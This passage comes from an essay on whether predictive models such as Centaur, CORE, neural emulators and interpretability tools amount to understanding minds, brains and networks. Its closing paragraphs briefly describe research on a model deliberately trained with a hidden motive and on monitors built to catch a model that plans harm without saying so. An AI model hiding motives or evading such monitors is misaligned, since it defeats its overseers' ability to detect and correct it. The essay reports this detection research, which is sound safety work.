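| New people in the same experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| A familiar game with a third option | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

The first row compares Centaur with 14 established cognitive models, such as models of learning from reward, each of which applies to a limited range of experiments. Centaur did better in every experiment but one. The story in the second row was about magic carpets, while the training data used spaceships. The training data also contained no games with exactly three options and no logical reasoning.

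The margin over the cognitive models is partly due to how Binz and colleagues made the comparison. They fitted one set of parameters to everybody, but psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately. For the game with a third option, they took the parameters from a game with two. The cognitive model's typical probability for people's choices in that game was 0.38, barely better than the 0.33 from guessing, so beating it is not very impressive. The improvement over Llama is more informative, because it appears in all four rows and shows that training on some experiments helps with others.

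### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

People make similar choices from one moment to the next, so a model could predict them well from earlier choices while ignoring the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when it had no description of the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when it had no record of earlier choices.

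Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They tried three changes to the text:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J, whatever else the text contained.

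With the first and third changes, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. When it was given only the choices, it did so in two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

The test with the choices alone is strong evidence that patterns in people's choices account for much of Centaur's success. The result with the false order is harder to interpret, because Liu and Ding scored Centaur on the choices of real people who had never seen the order. If a transcript shows someone repeatedly choosing I after an order to choose J, the best prediction is that this person will keep ignoring the order. A model that understood the order perfectly could make that prediction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it makes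 some use of the words.

For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the researchers who developed Centaur about these results but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

### Predicting a choice and generating a session

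Centaur normally predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice before predicting the next. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines. The first machine pays out more until the odds suddenly reverse, and a few rounds later the person switches to the second for good. A model that always gives a 95% chance to the person's previous choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual choices is 0.92. But if the model generates its own choices, it ignores the payouts and switches at random about once every 20 rounds.

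*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction to test Centaur. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted less clearly to the reversal, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second game, people explore more if they have six choices left than if they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but its own play didn't show this effect. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it predicted people's choices less well than a cognitive model did, and it made many more errors than people do when it took the test itself.

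Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for the second game, in which Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often Centaur made the best choice as the game went on. The two findings are compatible, because a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour when people change theirs. Namazova and colleagues' finding is more relevant to whether Centaur captures what the game was designed to measure.

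In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether Centaur generalises, drawing on a larger collection of more than 25 million responses from about 208,000 people. They mainly studied why language models trained to be useful assistants predict people less well, and they tested Centaur to see whether further training must have this effect. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is good evidence against the charge that Centaur merely memorised its training data. It doesn't show that Centaur follows instructions, since patterns in people's choices might also carry over to new tasks.

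### A smaller model that predicts better

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) introduced CORE, a model with about 450,000 parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. CORE combines a few principles from psychology instead of starting from a language model. It reads a transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and stores associations in six layers of memory. Each update stores only the difference between the input and the memory's prediction, scaled by a learning rate. If a memory predicts 8, the input is 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the update adds half of the difference, so the next prediction is 9. Old associations fade at a rate that depends on the context.

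On about 600,000 held-out choices, CORE typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person made, and Centaur assigned 0.52. The comparison gives CORE an advantage, because CORE had trained on other people's sessions from all 62 studies, whereas Centaur had trained on only part of the larger collection. But CORE also beat a standard network of the same configuration, trained on the same experiments, in every study.

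Binz and Schulz also had CORE generate whole sessions, the test Namazova and colleagues wanted. They checked 67 effects reported in the original studies and found 50 of them in CORE's behaviour. CORE reproduced all 11 effects concerning exploration but only 7 of 12 concerning language and social judgement. It reproduced only 22 effects without its layers and 42 without forgetting. Binz and Schulz could therefore learn which principles matter for which kinds of behaviour, which is much harder with Centaur.

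CORE still isn't fully interpretable. Nobody assigned meanings to the 128 dimensions in each layer. Binz and Schulz found afterwards that learning rates in one layer mostly fall as a game goes on, as theories of ideal learning predict, but they acknowledge that the model's computations are not interpretable, even though its principles are. The most accurate description of CORE is mathematical. Even "prediction error", which sounds like a semantic term, is defined in the equations as one list of numbers minus another.

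### Neural emulators

Some researchers would make prediction the main aim. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes training models on simultaneous recordings of an animal's brain and behaviour until they can continue both as the animal would. Neuroscientists usually look for explicit equations that describe necessary causes of the behaviour and start from single neurons or something smaller. Mitelut drops all three requirements. An emulator can be any network and can use coarse signals, such as the average activity of a brain region. Its quality depends only on how closely its output matches the animal's brain activity and behaviour in recordings not used for training.

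Mitelut argues for using models with no semantic interpretation, partly because explanation has progressed slowly. After more than a century, neuroscientists know much more about the brain's anatomy but still can't explain how a whole animal produces its behaviour. Meanwhile, networks trained only to predict have become very good at tasks such as translation. Researchers may also be able to collect enough data to train an emulator. Recording from 128 places in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would produce about 120 trillion measurements, roughly Mitelut's estimate of the amount of text used to train GPT-4. However, measurements a thousandth of a second apart are often nearly the same, so they probably contain much less information than the same number of words.

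Mitelut also argues that what a brain state does depends on its pattern of activity, not on how that pattern came about. Electrical stimulation during brain surgery can make patients see images, feel emotions or want to move without the usual causes. If this is right, a model that reproduced the pattern well enough might reproduce everything the brain does, perhaps including conscious experience.

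The surgical evidence supports only part of this. It shows that a current can replace the usual trigger, but the rest of the patient's brain is still present and may be producing most of the effect. Accurate prediction could not settle whether the same pattern in a computer would be conscious. Mitelut thinks that an emulator would capture the brain's causes implicitly, by learning how brain activity and behaviour develop together. This can fail. If an emulator were trained on one of the two brightness circuits' responses to light, those responses would not be enough to determine which wiring produced them.

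### The right answers for the wrong reasons

Many cognitive scientists think that even perfect prediction would not achieve their field's goal. When Centaur came out, Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that the goal is understanding, not prediction, and Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring" in a model built without a theory of cognition. Binz agreed that Centaur isn't yet a theory of the mind and said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

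A model can predict people well while working quite differently from them. The language models that researchers use to study reading increasingly differ from human readers, and Oh and Linzen (2026) think this is because the models have read far more than any person and can recall exact words from many pages earlier. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

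*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an example in which the model's behaviour does match people's. In one game, some people plan two steps ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players vary in the same way, but Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning. We couldn't learn how people plan from the match alone.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because a network like it could learn any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, like people, predicts human players much better than artificial ones. But they trained it on human choices, so this result doesn't show that it would have failed to learn other kinds of data.

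A defender of prediction can reply that most of these complaints are about prediction. Critics discovered Centaur's weaknesses by removing instructions, letting it play by itself, giving it new tasks and measuring its memory. None of these tests required them to interpret its internal states. Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach and ask only for more unusual test cases, while Namazova and colleagues suggest standard benchmarks for generated behaviour. If a model passed enough tests of this kind, it would be hard to argue that it relied on a shortcut.

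This is a good reply to the worry that models may fail outside their training data. The results for new mice and new stimuli, and the 67 effects used to test CORE, show that researchers can make such tests demanding. The reply is weaker against the worry about mechanisms, because some differences in wiring, like the one between the brightness circuits, appear only when researchers intervene on the wiring, though these interventions don't require semantic terms either.

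The reply also doesn't show that prediction amounts to understanding, though prediction can lead to understanding. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study how people choose between two products that four experts have each rated as good or bad. They used another language model to generate a possible strategy, in which people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this strategy did. In the cases where only Centaur was right, they found people following the best expert even when the other product had more good ratings.

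They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose that product A has a good rating only from the best expert, and product B only from the second and third. Counting good ratings gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. If each expert instead has half the weight of the one before, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75. When the second method counts for 90% of the average, B scores 0.875 and A scores higher, with 1. When it counts for half, B scores higher, with 1.375. The new model matched Centaur's accuracy, and a person can understand it. It is also easy to describe semantically, because it represents how much people trust each expert.

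### Meanings in the data

Even when nobody interprets a model's internal states, people have usually used semantic categories to choose its data. Levenstein and colleagues point out that even a purely descriptive model rests on assumptions about which variables to observe. The psychologists who ran the experiments in Centaur's training data had decided that pressing the J key meant choosing a slot machine and that certain numbers were rewards. Binz and colleagues then left out any experiment they couldn't express in words.

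In some models the categories are part of the training. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron to score people on 109 psychological traits and states, such as anxiety and conscientiousness, and to predict their answers and choices. Its predictions about individuals were correct 50% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose models. But Chiron was also trained on over a million individual decisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the named traits contributed. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that telling existing language models a person's age, nationality, diagnosis or questionnaire answers hardly changed how well they predicted that person's behaviour.

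Semantic categories also affect how researchers count tasks. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur isn't a general model of cognition because all it ever does is continue a story about someone in an experiment. On this view, continuing a story about gambling is the same kind of task as continuing one about memory. But one could equally say that all a brain ever does is turn sensory signals into muscle movements. We say that people do many tasks because we describe the tasks by what they are about, and the paper's argument works only if there is a reason not to describe Centaur's tasks the same way.

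In CORE, the meaning of words can matter to a prediction without being part of the model. Binz and Schulz trained CORE from scratch, so in the model the word "reward" is only a string of sounds. CORE should have learned just as well if they had consistently swapped every sound for another before training. But the people in the experiments understood the words and knew a great deal about the things they refer to. Binz and Schulz think CORE does worse on language and social judgement because it lacks this knowledge.

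The success of Centaur and CORE depended on semantic terms, because researchers used them to decide what to predict and what would count as a correct prediction. This doesn't show that semantic description is unavoidable, or that the models' internal states are about anything. As Egan argues, we can describe an ability by its content and still explain it without mentioning content. The mouse model depends least on meanings. Researchers trained it by comparing the light on a screen with the activity of neurons, and the training would have gone the same way if nobody had known what the videos showed.

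## Intervention on brains and on systems whose workings are fully known

The network trained on recordings from mice can predict how a neuron will respond to a new video. But doctors and experimenters also want to change what a brain does, for instance to stop a tremor or to find out whether certain cells help to produce a decision. They could choose an intervention by working out what the cells' activity represents, or by using a model that predicts the effect of a change without assigning any meaning to the activity. Researchers have used both approaches with monkeys.

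### Stimulating cells that respond to motion

In the early 1990s, Salzman, Britten and Newsome used electric current to change how monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, describes the design. The monkeys looked in the direction the dots seemed to drift and got a drink when they were right. The researchers recorded from a cluster of neurons in visual area MT that all fired fastest for the same direction of motion, and stimulated the cluster while the monkey watched the dots. The current shifted the monkey's reports toward that direction.

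Because only some of the dots move together, researchers can express the current's effect as a percentage of dots. Suppose that without the current, a monkey chooses left and right equally often when all the dots move randomly, but with the current, it does so only when 10% of the dots move left. The current then has about the same effect as making 10% of the dots move right. A current that only confused the monkey would not shift this balance point, but it would make the monkey's choices depend less on the dots.

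A semantic hypothesis guided the experiment, namely that activity in a cluster stands for motion in a particular direction. A sceptic can make the same prediction without saying that the firing stands for anything. The cells fire fastest when dots move right, and the monkey looks right when dots move right, so making the cells fire should make the monkey look right more often.

But suppose a monkey has learned to report rightward motion by looking left. Stimulating the cells should now make it look left more often if they stand for rightward motion, but it should still look right if they only trigger eye movements to the right. The semantic hypothesis covers every way of reporting the direction, whereas the sceptic must work out a new causal chain for each. Talk of beliefs had the same advantage over Stich's syntactic theory.

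A short label for a brain site's preferred direction, such as "rightward motion", is not always enough to predict the effect of applying current there. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging direction. Many MT cells also respond to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps us see depth. The monkeys did not have to judge depth, but the effect of the current still depended on how strongly the cells at a site were tuned to disparity.

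A group of cells can also contribute to several judgements. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes stimulation of a nearby area, MSTd, whose cells respond to the patterns of motion an animal sees as it moves. The current shifted the monkeys' judgements of whether the scene was rotating clockwise or anticlockwise and whether it was moving left or right. It also made the monkeys worse at telling the directions apart. Earlier studies often found this impairment with currents as low as 10 to 20 microamps, and at 80 microamps or more it can outweigh the shift. An experimenter can predict from the label which way the choices should shift, but not how much current will shift them without mainly disrupting them.

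Researchers need equations for quantities like these. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* presents a simulated circuit whose input represents moving dots, 80% of which move together in one of eight directions. Without stimulation, the circuit's estimate of the direction is almost exactly right. The modellers then stimulate the circuit at a fixed place and calculate how the estimate changes for each direction of the dots. They could run the equations for the cells without labels, but they had to specify which direction each part of the circuit stands for to turn the resulting activity into a judgement about the dots.

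### Pictures designed to drive neurons

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo controlled neurons with pictures instead of electric current. They designed the pictures using an artificial neural network as a model of the monkey's visual system, and recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. In a short early report, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), they set out to push the firing of a single site above the highest rate it naturally reaches, and to control a whole population. *Science* published the full study in 2019.

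An experimenter can use a model to find a picture that should raise one neuron's firing rate without changing another's, even without knowing what either neuron stands for. Suppose a picture has two patches with brightness x and y, and the model predicts that neuron A will fire at 3x + y and neuron B at x + 3y. Brightening the first patch by 3 and dimming the second by 1 changes A's predicted rate by 9 − 1 = 8 and B's by 3 − 3 = 0. Real pictures have thousands of pixels, and a deep network's predictions are not simple sums, but a computer can still calculate how the prediction would change with each pixel, alter the picture slightly and repeat. The final picture need not show any recognisable object.

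Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes the team saying that such a model is already useful, whether or not anyone understands how it works. But, as with Centaur, people had used semantic categories to prepare the data. The researchers trained their networks on more than a million images, each labeled with its most prominent object.

This kind of control does not necessarily require object labels. Wang and colleagues trained their model of the mouse cortex directly on neurons' responses to videos, and in principle one could use such a model to design pictures in the same way. Object labels are one source of good features for a model, but once the model can predict the neurons' responses, designing a picture no longer depends on the labels.

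The goal of the V4 experiment was also easy to state without semantic terms, because it was a pattern of firing rates. Salzman and his colleagues, by contrast, wanted to change what a monkey reported about the world. To make a monkey report a face with synthetic pictures, an experimenter would need to know which patterns of activity lead to that report. The experimenter could find them by trial and error, but would still have to describe the goal as a report of a face.

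### Activity that resists running backwards

Research on the motor cortex has moved some way from semantic to mathematical description, as *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* recounts. Many researchers now model the whole population of cells as a dynamical system that generates the movement:

τ dr/dt = h(r) + u(t)

Here r is the activity of the population, h describes how the cells affect one another, and u is the input from elsewhere. The brightness circuit is a simple case, with h(r) = −r + wr and u = I. On this view, activity can drive a movement without matching the hand's speed or force at any moment.

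One practical use of the equation is in brain-computer interfaces, which record neurons and convert their activity into, for example, the movement of a cursor. The recordings are noisy, but a model of the dynamics helps to correct them. Suppose the model predicts from current activity that the next value will be 8, and the electrode then reads 12. If the two figures are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their average, 10, will typically be off by about 30% less than either. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* argues that if the dynamics are real, one should be able to use them this way. Its estimates of the dynamics were consistent from day to day, so they probably did not just reflect noise.

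Oby and colleagues (2025) tested the dynamics more directly with a brain-computer interface. They asked monkeys to reverse the natural time course of their population activity, and the monkeys could not.

Two cells are enough to show why a circuit might have this limit. Suppose cell A receives an outside input I, and cell B receives a signal only from A:

τ dA/dt = −A + I

τ dB/dt = −B + A

If both start at zero and the input is 10, then after one time constant A has reached 6.3 and B only 2.6. When the input stops, A also falls first. In the state space, the activity follows a loop in which A rises, B rises, A falls and B falls. No input to A can reverse the loop, because B would have to rise while A was still at zero. When A is zero, the second equation becomes τ dB/dt = −B, so B can only fall or stay at zero.

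An experimenter could easily reverse it by putting a current into B. The limit applies only to what the circuit can do with its usual inputs, which is the kind of limit Oby and colleagues were testing. Their result supports the view that the time course comes from the circuit and is not just a habit that monkeys can drop at will. It doesn't show that the motor cortex has wiring like this, or that much longer training would never help.

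The hypothesis and the test did not depend on what the activity was about. The experimenters chose the rule that turned activity into feedback, and they defined the time course and its reversal geometrically. From a semantic description of the two cells, such as that A stands for a plan and B for a movement, we might expect A to come first usually, but we could not conclude that the reverse order is impossible.

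### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even when an experiment on a brain succeeds, researchers have no known answer against which to check their understanding of the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a computer chip that engineers understand at every level. Others had already photographed the chip, traced the wiring among its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches), and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

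Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator and treated each game as a behaviour. They damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while any one of another 200 stopped two and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Damaging any one of the remaining transistors, about 45%, stopped none of the games.

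A transistor helps to carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any game may use. A neuroscientist who found 186 parts that were each necessary for only one behaviour might still mistakenly conclude that the chip had a Donkey Kong transistor.

The mistake is easy to reproduce with the adding circuit. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which gives 11 without carrying, but 1 + 3 is 01 + 11, which requires a carry. If the wire for the first carry is stuck at zero, the circuit still adds 1 and 2 correctly but gives 2 as the sum of 1 and 3. If Space Invaders needs only the first sum before it draws a picture, and Donkey Kong needs the second, cutting the wire stops only Donkey Kong, even though the wire's function is not specific to that game.

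The lesion results were correct for the games tested, and anyone who repeats the damage in the same simulation will stop the same games. But the label "Donkey Kong transistor" gives us no reason to expect an effect on a fourth game. If we know that the wire carries a 1, we can predict that any program that needs that carry will go wrong. An intervention can therefore succeed every time even though the description attached to it is wrong.

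Other methods misled in similar ways. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel that the system had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as V1 cells are to orientation. But none of the five examples they show directly helps set the brightness, and they think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A program for sorting cells by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one.

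They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. The chip does use both signals, but knowing about them explains little about how it processes information. A neuroscientist who found similar signals in a brain would probably think them important.

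Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips. A brain evolved and can often reorganise itself after damage, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. One could also object that Jonas and Kording's experiments were crude by neuroscientists' standards, because they examined the chip only while it was starting up a game, when it was doing many things at once and nobody was playing. They agree that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out. Salzman and his colleagues had more of this control, because their monkeys performed a single judgement while the experimenters varied the dots. The chip study is therefore a better argument against interpreting lesions during complex behaviour than against learning from interventions in general.

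### Meaning, function or the right variables

The simulator is a complete mathematical description of the chip. It predicts every game and the effect of damaging any transistor, so it meets the norms of fit, prediction and intervention about as well as a description can. Anything still missing would be something that helps people understand the chip and know which changes to make.

Jonas and Kording's suggestion is mostly about function. They write that the most obvious help would have been better theories, because someone who knew that the chip had adders could have looked for them. They describe a satisfactory understanding as a hierarchy in which transistors make up gates, gates make up an adder, and the adder works with registers, which each store one number. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

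Finding the function depends on choosing the right variables. Suppose four wires hold a binary number that a program keeps increasing by one. As the number goes from 6 to 7 to 8, the wires go from 0110 to 0111 to 1000, so one wire changes at the first step and all four change at the second. Someone recording each wire separately would see irregular bursts of activity, but the same recordings would show a steady count if the four wires were read together as one number.

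Describing the register as adding one requires an interpretation, because its wires have to stand for a number. In Egan's terms, though, the content is only mathematical, since it doesn't matter whether the program is counting barrels or seconds. Dewhurst would say that even the number is optional, since we could list what follows each pattern of voltages without interpreting any of them. For a register with eight wires, "add one" replaces a list of 256 entries, but it doesn't add to what the simulator can predict.

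Content about the game matters for a different kind of intervention. A player who wants an extra life has to find the place in memory that holds the number of lives, and knowing about adders and registers is not enough to find it. To say what that place is for, we have to mention something in the game. Labeling the adder this way would be a mistake, because it might update the number of lives at one moment and the position of a barrel at the next.

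A sceptic could find the right memory location by changing each one in turn and watching the screen, without assuming that any location represented anything. But to know when to stop, the sceptic would have to recognise an extra life on the screen. The semantic terms would then belong to the sceptic's goal and not to the theory of the chip, which is roughly Egan's view.

Jonas and Kording's methods therefore missed mainly function and the variables that go with it. Content about the games would not have explained why a broken carry wire stopped Donkey Kong. If anything, describing the transistors by the games they affected led to the mistake.

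### Labels in artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are a second case in which nothing is hidden, and even very small ones can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that Hilton's group thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and failed.

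The 432 numbers consist of 16 weights that connect the input to 16 units, 256 that connect these units to one another, and 160 that connect them to the ten possible answers. To explain such a network by Hilton's standard, one has to estimate how often it is right by reasoning from its structure instead of trying it on examples. This does not involve meanings. With ten possible answers, a very crude estimate is 10%, since guessing would be right that often. A good explanation would get much closer to the true figure. So people can know every equation and still lack a purely mathematical kind of understanding, which adding labels would not necessarily supply.

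Most research on larger networks tries to label their parts. In AXRP's *41* (2025), which discusses one way of splitting up a network's parameters, Lee Sharkey separates two steps in this work. A mathematical description breaks the network into unlabelled parts, such as single units or directions in the state space of its activity. A semantic description then says what each part stands for or does. Sharkey thinks we need both. The full list of weights is the most accurate mathematical description of a network, but it is extremely long, and we can't learn from it what any of the weights mean.

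Sharkey adds a third step, testing the labels. Suppose researchers think that a certain direction in a French-speaking network stands for the gender of a noun. If they remove it, the network should begin to write "le table" instead of "la table" but still put verbs in the right tense. If the tenses go wrong as well, the label is too narrow or the direction mixes several things together. The reasoning is the same as in the MT experiments, but in a network researchers can remove a direction exactly and repeat the test on thousands of sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the risk of failing such a test part of their definition of the field, whose explanations they say must be causal and falsifiable.

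Labels need such tests because plausible ones are easy to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on artificial networks has the same problem. Several popular methods, even some causal ones, give convincing explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The paper recommends comparing every explanation with explicit alternatives. For a label, these would include the possibility that the method would give the same label to a random network.

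Researchers also disagree about which parts to label. Many came to think that single units were the wrong variables, because a famous unit in one image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, so they trained a second network to split the activity into cleaner parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this view was largely a misreading. Cammarata's group had found almost no easily interpreted units in the last layer of an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, the best variables may often be the units that the network's designers specified.

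### Turning activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that translates a network's activity directly into sentences, without searching for parts. The method starts with a pattern of activity inside a language model, written as a vector. One copy of the model turns the vector into a short text, and another copy estimates the vector from the text alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is close to the original.

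Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result from 0 (no better than always giving the average vector) to 1 (an exact match). Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. But a high score doesn't prove that the sentences are true, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" meant something that had nothing to do with rabbits. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise text that drifts too far from normal language. One still has to test whether the words have their usual meaning.

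They did this by having the model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They converted both versions into vectors and added the difference between them to the model's activity. When they made this change strong enough, the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

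The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The texts also contain false details, such as a white jacket that did not appear in the couplet. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the word "rabbit" described something that affected the rhyme. The vector the researchers added is a list of numbers, and it would have had the same effect under any other description. But they found it by editing words, and it is hard to see how they would have chosen it from the numbers alone.

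The method has also helped with practical problems. An early version of one model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time without them.

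Some research groups have become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by splitting it into interpretable components and working out how they interact. Such complete accounts have proved difficult to produce. Translating network activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on it, though Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

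The team's priorities partly reflect its need to catch a model that is planning something harmful without saying so, and to find out why a model misbehaved. People describe these goals by what the model's states are about, as with the extra life in the video game, so a text that mentions a harmful plan is easier to use than a vector.
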